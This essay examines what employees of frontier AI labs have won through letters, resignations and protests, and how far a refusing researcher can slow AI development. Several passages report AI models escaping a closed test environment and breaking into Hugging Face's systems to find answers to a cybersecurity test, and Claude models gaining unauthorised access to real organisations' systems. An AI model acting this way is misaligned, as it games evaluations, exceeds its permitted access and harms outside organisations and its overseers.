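Publicity had a more consistent effect, particularly when reporters uncovered something the company had denied or did not know. OpenAI amended its Pentagon deal after it set off a boycott and weeks of bad press. Google's deal two months later had weaker limits but attracted less attention, and its terms did not change. Workers can seldom create that much publicity alone, but they are often the only people who can give reporters the documents.

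## What have employees of the frontier AI labs won?

Employees of the frontier labs have helped change their companies' rules, political spending and at least one military contract. They have had less success slowing AI development itself, and there is no known case of a lab delaying a model mainly because its staff demanded it. Nearly all of a lab's staff have threatened to leave only once. They did so to bring back their chief executive, and they forced out most of a board whose job was to restrain the company.

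### The revolt at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Natasha McCauley, one of its directors, later testified that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors". On Friday 17 November the board fired Sam Altman. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Fortune (2026) reported.

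By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had hired Altman to run a new AI group. In a letter, OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him there unless the directors resigned and Altman returned (Zahn, 2023, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*). More than 500 people had signed it that morning. By Tuesday at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Altman returned five days after he was fired, and three of the four directors left the board.

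The employees could act so quickly because they risked little by signing. Gulf News reported that their letter said Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", so hardly anyone was likely to end up out of work. Doing nothing could have lost them money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but they had not yet sent the money. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the sale might collapse if Altman stayed away.

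Employees had little reason to free ride. Someone who didn't sign could still have sold shares if Altman returned, but would have avoided almost nothing by holding out. Holding out may even have been harder than signing. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reported that some employees felt pressure to sign. It also reported that most of them did not want to work for Microsoft, and that a former employee called the threat to leave a bluff. The directors never found out how many people would have left.

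The employees also had powerful allies. Shontell (2023) reported in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. The revolt is therefore weak evidence of what employees could win against their company's investors. If the same people threatened to leave unless OpenAI slowed down, probably no large company would offer them all jobs, and a slowdown would probably reduce the value of their shares.

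Measured by size, this was a level-three outcome, because the employees changed who governed the company. But they also undid the board's attempt to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and then Campbell's team. The old board might not have prevented these closures, but it had shown it was willing to overrule Altman.

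Many signers probably didn't think they were choosing between safety and money. The board had not clearly explained the firing, and the signers complained about this in their letter. Even Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed it. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to Piper's summary of the terms, reproduced by the software developer Willison, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

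The promise of lifelong silence may not have been enforceable. According to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, the employment contract mentioned only a "general release", which normally means giving up legal claims and does not include a promise of silence. But the post's author had not seen the contracts, and few people would want to test the argument in court with millions of dollars at stake.

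Within about a week of Piper's report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise. This was a level-three concession, and only a few people had to take a risk to win it. It cost OpenAI almost no revenue, and keeping the terms would have made recruiting harder because researchers could now read about them.

In June, 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The group asked the labs to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report risks to boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

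No lab is on record as accepting all four requests. A California law passed in 2025 met some of them by protecting certain employees who report catastrophic risks and by requiring the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The letter probably helped bring the idea to legislators' attention, but they had several other reasons to regulate the labs. These protections make it safer for employees to speak up but do not slow development.

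### The Pentagon letters

When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in February 2026 to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, employees of its rivals tried to stop their own companies from giving in. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google initially signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to The Decoder. The number of signatures later grew to almost 1,000, TechRadar reported. The signatories demanded that the two companies' leaders "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's terms, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

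The organisers understood that they faced a coordination problem. They wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that another would yield, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". More than 100 AI staff at Google sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Employees of rival labs also supported Anthropic in a court brief, according to Fortune (2026). Workers at Microsoft and Amazon joined in and added their own demands, including more openness about contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

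Both companies signed anyway, OpenAI within hours of Anthropic's refusal and Google in April. Employees could see from the letter where their colleagues stood, but it gave neither company's managers any assurance that the other would refuse. If both had refused, the Pentagon would have had fewer strong models to choose from. Once OpenAI had signed, Google could no longer keep such technology from the military by refusing. The leaders were publicly divided too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and Altman indirectly criticized Anthropic in return.

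The closest employees have come to a victory is OpenAI's later amendment to its contract, a level-two change for which the employees share credit with QuitGPT. Google employees did not win even a level-two change. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who lobbied against the deal, had begun in January by trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to immigration agencies whose officers had killed at least two people. After resigning, Turner said on an online forum that he could not say he had "defied" and then "won".

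Employees may have had more influence at Anthropic. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that researchers there complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash. Anthropic's managers had chosen the limits themselves, so keeping them was not a concession to staff. But the company has acknowledged that it could lose employees who joined for its safety mission, so staff opinion could have made the limits harder to abandon, even if nobody threatened to quit.

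### Pacing the Frontier

Employees turned to the pace of development on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,100 staff of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A few days before it was published, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

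The signers asked the US government to back work between countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI development as it becomes automated. They wanted to be able to slow down later, with someone outside the companies checking that everyone complied, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

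By one count soon after the launch, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces these figures, which are approximate because they use staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic's share was about twice the share of Alphabet's employees who signed the Maven letter in 2018. But people had much less reason to be afraid of signing this letter, because it asked nothing of their employers and its signers included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

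Mowshowitz thinks the cautious wording was wise, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was already time for one. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the statement "softpedaling". He thought a phrase like "emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems when many experts mean the end of humanity. Both may be right, since a blunter letter would have told the public more, but fewer senior people would have signed it.

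John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at another lab, said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. The statement established that common knowledge even among research heads at rival labs, but it did not commit any of them to pause if the others did.

Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. These level-one outcomes came easily because the companies had their own reasons to want rules that would also bind their competitors.

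The government does not appear to have replied to the letter directly. Altman was due to meet officials and lawmakers that week, according to the newsletter mtslive, in *7/28*. In late September OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump, but Curi does not connect it with the letter. The government was also hearing opposing views. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* came out, Microsoft had organised a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Governments would find it much harder to control the pace of development if thousands of organisations could copy and modify the models. Willison reports that 235 companies signed Microsoft's letter, including the chipmaker Nvidia and, later, OpenAI.

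### A resignation and the calls to slow down

On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first, because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this time, colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee,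 the more concerned they are". Hirschman worried that people who leave take their complaints with them, but here one researcher's resignation encouraged those who remained to speak up.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives a less flattering explanation of why the news spread so far. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready, Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day, and Lambert suspects that advocacy groups knew in advance. Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere, but considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He argues more persuasively that, after the attack on Hugging Face and several striking AI results in mathematics, many more people were ready to pay attention to a warning they might have ignored a year before.

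Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman agreed and made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

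Calling for a slowdown is a level-one outcome. Letting evaluators in changes a company's own rules, so it reaches level three if the companies follow through. But it gives no one new power over the pace of development. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Amodei and the other chief executives also said none of them could slow down alone. The employees had said the same in July, so the executives could agree with their staff without changing their own schedules.

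It is hard to say how much of this the employees caused. Coxon's resignation came first, and his colleagues' support made it embarrassing for Anthropic to say nothing. But the companies had also just learned that their models could do real damage. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Those discoveries would have given Amodei a reason to speak even if Coxon had stayed. The employees probably affected the timing and tone of the calls more than their content.

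### Donations, state laws and dismissals

Some of the best evidence of employees' influence concerns politics. Curi reported in October that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company had recently supported an Illinois bill on transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. If the employees are right, they reached level three in both cases.

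Top researchers have unusual leverage because they are scarce. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation to keep these researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. This source was unsympathetic to the researchers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their success, but may have blamed them partly to criticise the company's managers.

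An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company welcomed internal debate, but that its positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology and how quickly that technology was advancing. Another explanation, which people close to the labs gave Curi, was that the public had turned against AI, some regulation had come to seem inevitable, and executives had decided they would do better by shaping the rules than by fighting them.

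Public opinion explains companies' support for the state bills well, because a company that expects a law anyway has good reason to support a version it can accept. It explains the cancelled donation less well, because Brockman could have kept giving money to influence the new rules, and researchers had objected to that particular group. The employees were not the only critics, since QuitGPT had also demanded that OpenAI's executives stop funding the industry's political groups. But cancelling one payment is less than the promise the boycotters wanted, and Brockman could still make the donation later.

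On 1 October, the day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that the company had limited tolerance for dissent, though it may have been protecting its secrets, as any lab has to. Either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to journalists, which matters because leaked information helped the workers' cause more than protests did at Polaroid and Microsoft.

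### The lifelong promise at DeepMind

When Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind, she made public the contract clause behind its lifetime ban on criticism. She looked at other frontier labs and found none with such a restrictive clause, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). "Criticism is not disparagement," she told Steinhorn. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) reported that other employees then began to fight the clause.

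Steinhorn reported that by 1 December DeepMind was looking to amend existing contracts. An amendment would protect employees better than November's assurance that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees, because managers can change their minds about enforcement, as Google did about its pledge on weapons. The concession resembles the one OpenAI made in 2024. In each case a departing employee was willing to challenge the terms, the press reported them, and the company gave way within weeks.

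Liguori had wanted much more than the right to criticise. In a farewell letter reported by Biddle, she told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society was "a terrible idea". Google did not change its military contracts or its plans for AI agents. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report on others who left DeepMind over the same issue.

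### Has staff pressure delayed a model?

The closest case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. Nolan writes that they did so partly in response to the growing concern that had led to the July letter. If so, employees contributed to something close to a level-four outcome. But a company whose model has broken into another company's systems has an obvious reason to stop and investigate, whatever its staff think. The pause was also short. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the employees published their letter. It had also said that none of the models it was about to release were involved in the attack, so the investigation may not have delayed any product.

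In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Shelving the model is a level-four event, but there is no public evidence that employees campaigned for it. Curi's article on researchers' influence, published four days after the news, does not mention the model.

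Jain had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and the people who ran the tests were employees too. But they influenced the release through their ordinary jobs, using standards the company had already adopted. This may be a more effective way for employees to delay a model than a petition, since managers who ignore a failed test have to explain why they set the standard. However, it works only if managers continue to respect the results. The delay was also brief, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

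Employees may also affect the pace in ways outsiders can't see. A manager who expects the best researchers to object to a risky training run might drop it before anyone writes a letter. The investor who told Curi that labs must emphasise safety to keep their staff was describing this kind of pressure. If such pressure is common, the public record understates what employees have achieved. But it cannot have slowed the labs much, because they kept releasing stronger models throughout 2026.

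Governments have more clearly delayed models than employees have. In the two months before the July letter, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither company's staff had forced a delay like that, which may be one reason more than 1,000 of them addressed their request to the US government instead of their own managers.

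## Who or what replaces a worker who refuses?

Researchers who refuse to work on a model slow its development only by the amount of work that nobody else does in their place. Replaceability is how much of the missing work another person, company, country or machine makes up. A lab can hire someone new. If it can't, a rival may build a similar model a few months later, and if every American lab stops, a Chinese one may carry on. Labs can also hand more and more of the work to AI models.

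### A colleague

Suppose a researcher leaves a lab, the post stays empty for three months, and the successor is 90% as productive. In the first year the lab loses all of the researcher's output for three months and a tenth of it for the other nine:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, or about a third of a year's output.

The lab's first-year loss depends heavily on how quickly it can find a replacement and how good that person is. After that, the lab loses a tenth of a year's output each year.

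| Time the post is empty | Successor's productivity | First-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 100% | 8% |
| Three months | 90% | 32.5% |
| Six months | 70% | 65% |
| A year | No successor | 100% |

A single resignation probably belongs near the top of the table. Three hundred resignations in the same week would belong nearer the bottom, because the lab would quickly run out of good candidates and would have lost many of the people who could train newcomers. Losing 300 people at once therefore disrupts a lab more than losing them one at a time over several years.

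The industry can lose much less output than the lab does. If the researcher goes straight to a rival and fills a post that would otherwise have gone to someone 90% as productive, the rival gains 0.1 of a year's output and the industry loses only 0.225. If the rival creates a new post for the researcher, it gains a full year's output, and the industry ends up 0.675 of a year ahead because it has kept the researcher and gained the successor. A researcher who resigns in protest and joins a competitor can therefore speed up the field.

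If the researcher leaves the industry altogether, the industry's loss depends largely on where the successor comes from. A lab that poaches a successor from a rival leaves a gap there. If the rival also needs three months to find a replacement 90% as good, it loses another 0.27 of a year's output within the same twelve months, which brings the industry's loss to about 0.6. The scarcer good researchers are, the more often labs will poach from each other.

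The best AI researchers are very scarce. Curi reported that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Labs also give them favourable vesting schedules and let them say more or less what they like online. Suppose a lab pays one researcher $200 million over four years when it could hire a good one for $5 million a year. Its managers presumably think the first researcher is worth about $45 million a year more, so they would not expect to find a nearly equal replacement quickly.

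But a researcher's pay is a better measure of their value to one lab than of their effect on the speed of the whole field. Being a few weeks ahead of a competitor can be worth billions of dollars to a company even if it barely changes when the technology arrives. Most of a lab's staff are also much easier to replace than its stars. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

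Amodei describes a way for researchers to use their scarcity without stopping work. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in believing this, since it is a large part of the case for Anthropic's existence, but the claim is plausible given what labs will pay for talent. The tactic is better suited to spreading safety practices than to slowing development, because the recruits still go to work at a lab.

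### A rival company

If a strike stops work at the leading lab, the next-best lab can still catch up. The strike therefore delays the most advanced AI by roughly the length of the stoppage or the leader's head start, whichever is shorter. If the leader is two months ahead, a year-long strike causes a delay of about two months. A strike at a lab that is behind may cause no delay at all.

According to Amodei, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to lead by less than a month when it most needs a lead. These estimates suggest that a strike at a single lab would have little effect if its rivals kept up their speed. But a rival might slow down a little if it no longer had anyone to chase, or if the strike emboldened its own staff.

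In autumn 2026 this problem divided people who mostly agreed that AI could be extremely dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander published an essay against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a unilateral pause, one company or country halts frontier development without its rivals' agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously must stop, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Employees of those companies should quit, whatever their role and however their employer compares with its competitors.

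Alexander would most like governments to agree on a mutual pause or, failing that, the most careful companies to do so. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so careful people should also prepare for a world without one. In that world, the careful companies try to stay ahead. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they stop and use their lead to make one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. If careful people have already quit and careful companies have already stopped, nobody is left to do this. He also thinks SURA would hurt the chances of a global pause.

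A researcher who quits may be replaced by someone just as productive but much less worried. Calculations of lost output don't measure this difference. If a safety researcher is the only person in a meeting who would object to a risky training run, a successor who is 90% as productive and never objects could be a very poor replacement.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that caution is expensive, and that a company needs a lead and some market power to afford it. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so continuing seems less dangerous to him than to most supporters of a pause. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the sponsorship does not affect his views.

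Mowshowitz replied that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He agreed that a global pause may well fail and that someone should prepare for that, which he called Alexander's strongest point. But he denied that each resignation helps one of these efforts at the expense of the other. He thought reasonable versions of SURA could help both, because a public resignation can make politicians more willing to act and the remaining labs more careful. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September gives this some support, since colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's warning. However, this is only one case, and the resignation did not stop the company's work.

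Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the idea that well-meaning people should race. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) compares Alexander's plan with openly nationalist calls for American dominance. Buterin writes that the tone is very different, but both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and must therefore build powerful AI first. He prefers a rule that would work well if everyone followed it. If every lab that considers itself the careful one speeds up, the race gets faster, even if each lab is sincere. He describes his confidence in these views as medium.

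*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints part of Alexander's answer. Alexander wrote that he favours bargaining first, but if it fails, people should not press the better side to surrender. He would not ask good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace replies with an analogy in which a government discovers two militias planning coups. One belongs to the drug cartels, and the other says it will seize power first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace doubts that the government should reward the second militia for its good intentions.

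The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger the world, whereas Pace thinks a careful company's superintelligence might. The strength of Alexander's case depends on whether a careful company would build a much safer system than its rivals. Nobody has good evidence on this yet, because nobody has built superintelligence.

### Pausing without surrendering

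Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one lab stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, then resume if other labs don't follow. The lab's researchers would move to alignment and product work in the meantime. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every competitor, and change the definition later if others joined. It could also use much of its idle training capacity to serve customers, so such a pause might cost less than a complete shutdown.

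Irving's pause is conditional: a lab halts unilaterally but continues the halt only if its rivals also halt. In the other kind of conditional pause, a lab keeps working and promises to stop when its rivals do. Irving argues that this isn't always easier, even though the lab gives up nothing at first, because managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals had done or would do, and companies don't often do that.

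A simple game shows what each side of the dispute has to believe. Suppose a careful company and a less careful rival each choose whether to pause or race, and the careful company cares only about the chance that AI turns out well. The figures are invented.

| Chance that AI turns out well | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company pauses | 90% | 50% |
| Careful company races | 70% | 60% |

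The careful company should race if its rival is sure to race, because 60% is better than 50%, and pause if its rival is sure to pause. This is an assurance game, like the one in the flooded town.

Now suppose the rival will race unless the careful company pauses, and will follow a pause with probability p. A pause then gives a good outcome with a chance of 90p + 50(1 − p), or 50 + 40p, in percentage points. Racing gives 60, so the pause is better if

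50 + 40p > 60, which means p > 25%.

Irving's version changes the cost of failure. If the rival doesn't follow, the careful company resumes after a few weeks, having lost some of its lead. Suppose this makes the chance of a good outcome 58% instead of 50%. The condition becomes

58 + 32p > 60, which means p > about 6%.

A company could therefore have good reason to try a short pause even if it thinks its rival is unlikely to follow. But a rival that knows the pause will end can wait it out. If only an open-ended halt would persuade the rival, the smaller sacrifice of a short pause achieves very little.

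| What the careful company believes | Best choice |
|---|---|
| The rival will race whatever happens | Race |
| The rival has a 10% chance of following any pause | A limited pause |
| The rival has a 40% chance of following an open-ended pause and almost none of following a limited one | An open-ended pause |
| The rival will stop only under an agreement that both can check | A promise to pause if the rival does |
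| The rival is far more dangerous (20% instead of 50% if it races alone) | An open-ended pause only if p is above 57% |
| The careful company's AI would be as dangerous as the rival's | Pause |

Alexander's view is closest to the first and fifth rows, and Pace's is closest to the last. Irving's proposal matters most to people whose views fall between these, who think a careful company has some advantage but also think its rivals might listen.

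The game leaves out profit. A company that wants to win the market may do best by racing while its rival pauses, in which case even a rival's sincere promise to pause would not persuade it to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation this way. Companies in this position would need a law, or outsiders able to check and enforce an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

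Employees could partly avoid this problem by refusing at several labs at once. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough employees at every frontier lab sign. The signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects. The organisers would first survey staff on what wording they would accept. The pledge addresses the fear of being overtaken, because a rival whose own researchers had stopped could not easily take the lead. But if too few employees signed at any one lab, the pledge would not take effect at any of them.

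### Two pauses in 2026

The labs have already tried stopping alone, though only briefly. OpenAI did so after the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft.

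Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and said no incident had prompted it. A reader of the essay, commenting under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That is close to what Irving had asked for four weeks earlier, except that Anthropic did not stop all of its capabilities research. It is a level-four event on the five-level scale, but Amodei presented it as the company's own decision, and there is no public evidence that employees demanded it.

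The six-week delay probably won't slow AI much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect can be this small because the company's other research continues. Workers who want to slow development would face the same problem if they refused to work on one training run but kept running the experiments that improve the next one.

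Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, which cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors did not object, especially because the shares had fallen the week before. But it gives managers at other labs slightly less reason to assume that any delay will frighten shareholders.

### Another country

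If every American lab stopped, Chinese developers would replace them. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By the rule used above, the stoppage would delay the frontier by at most about 6 to 12 months if the Chinese labs kept going.

*Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down for a month without losing its lead, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin with an agreement only among themselves. A reply to the post measures that lead with an index of general capability kept by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.5 Pro became the first model to pass a score of 162 on 23 April 2026, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 when it came out on 23 October. The gap was therefore six months, at the low end of Amodei's range.

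The index compares publicly available models. Labs may have stronger ones in private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Catching up could also take longer than six months if Chinese labs depend on American progress. Some Americans call them "distillation attackers", meaning that they train on the output of American models. Buterin finds it hard to take the insult seriously, but if the accusation is largely true, a halt in America would deprive Chinese labs of some of their training material.

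Open-weight models make replacement easier still, because people could keep using and modifying those already released even if everyone who built them went on strike. A strike can delay only the next open model. Axios reported in the summer that open-weight models were closing the gap with the leading labs' models.

How much the six months matter depends on how people want to use them. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to slow down as well. His proposal is similar to Irving's limited pause, but applied to countries. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

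Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he does want a slowdown, and wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Six months would be only part of that time. An American walkout might give safety researchers a useful few months or start negotiations, but workers in one country could not delay the technology for years unless people in China also slowed down.

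### AI models

A lab whose researchers walk out could use AI models to do their work. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. In September Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Both statements come from a company that was about to sell shares, but there is outside evidence too.

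METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers software can check.

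If the trend continued, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), and reach three months of full-time work in early 2028. Forecasters have found this hard to predict. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

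In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

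Automation could greatly reduce the output a lab loses when a researcher refuses. If AI models took over more than 80% of the departing researcher's work at once, the loss would fall from 0.325 to less than 0.065 of a year's output, or under three and a half weeks' worth. But models that write 80% of the code don't necessarily do 80% of the research, and everything else may depend on the work that remains.

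Judgement seems to be a large part of the work that still needs people. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can check the answer to a coding problem immediately, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so labs have much more trouble training models to choose research directions.

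For a time, then, automation could give the remaining researchers more leverage. Suppose a researcher's project takes 80 days of coding and experiments and 20 days of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If the researcher refuses to work for 20 days, that holds up a fifth of a project. If AI cuts the 80 days to 8 and the researcher does only the deciding and interpreting, the same refusal holds up an entire project, five times as much as before, even though each project needs far less human work.

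Each month of delay also prevents more progress when a lab is moving faster. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it was in early 2025, stopping it for one month now prevents as much progress as stopping it for two months would have then. If only a few dozen people supply the judgement a lab needs, they could organise more easily than thousands could, though the lab could also afford to offer each of them very generous pay.

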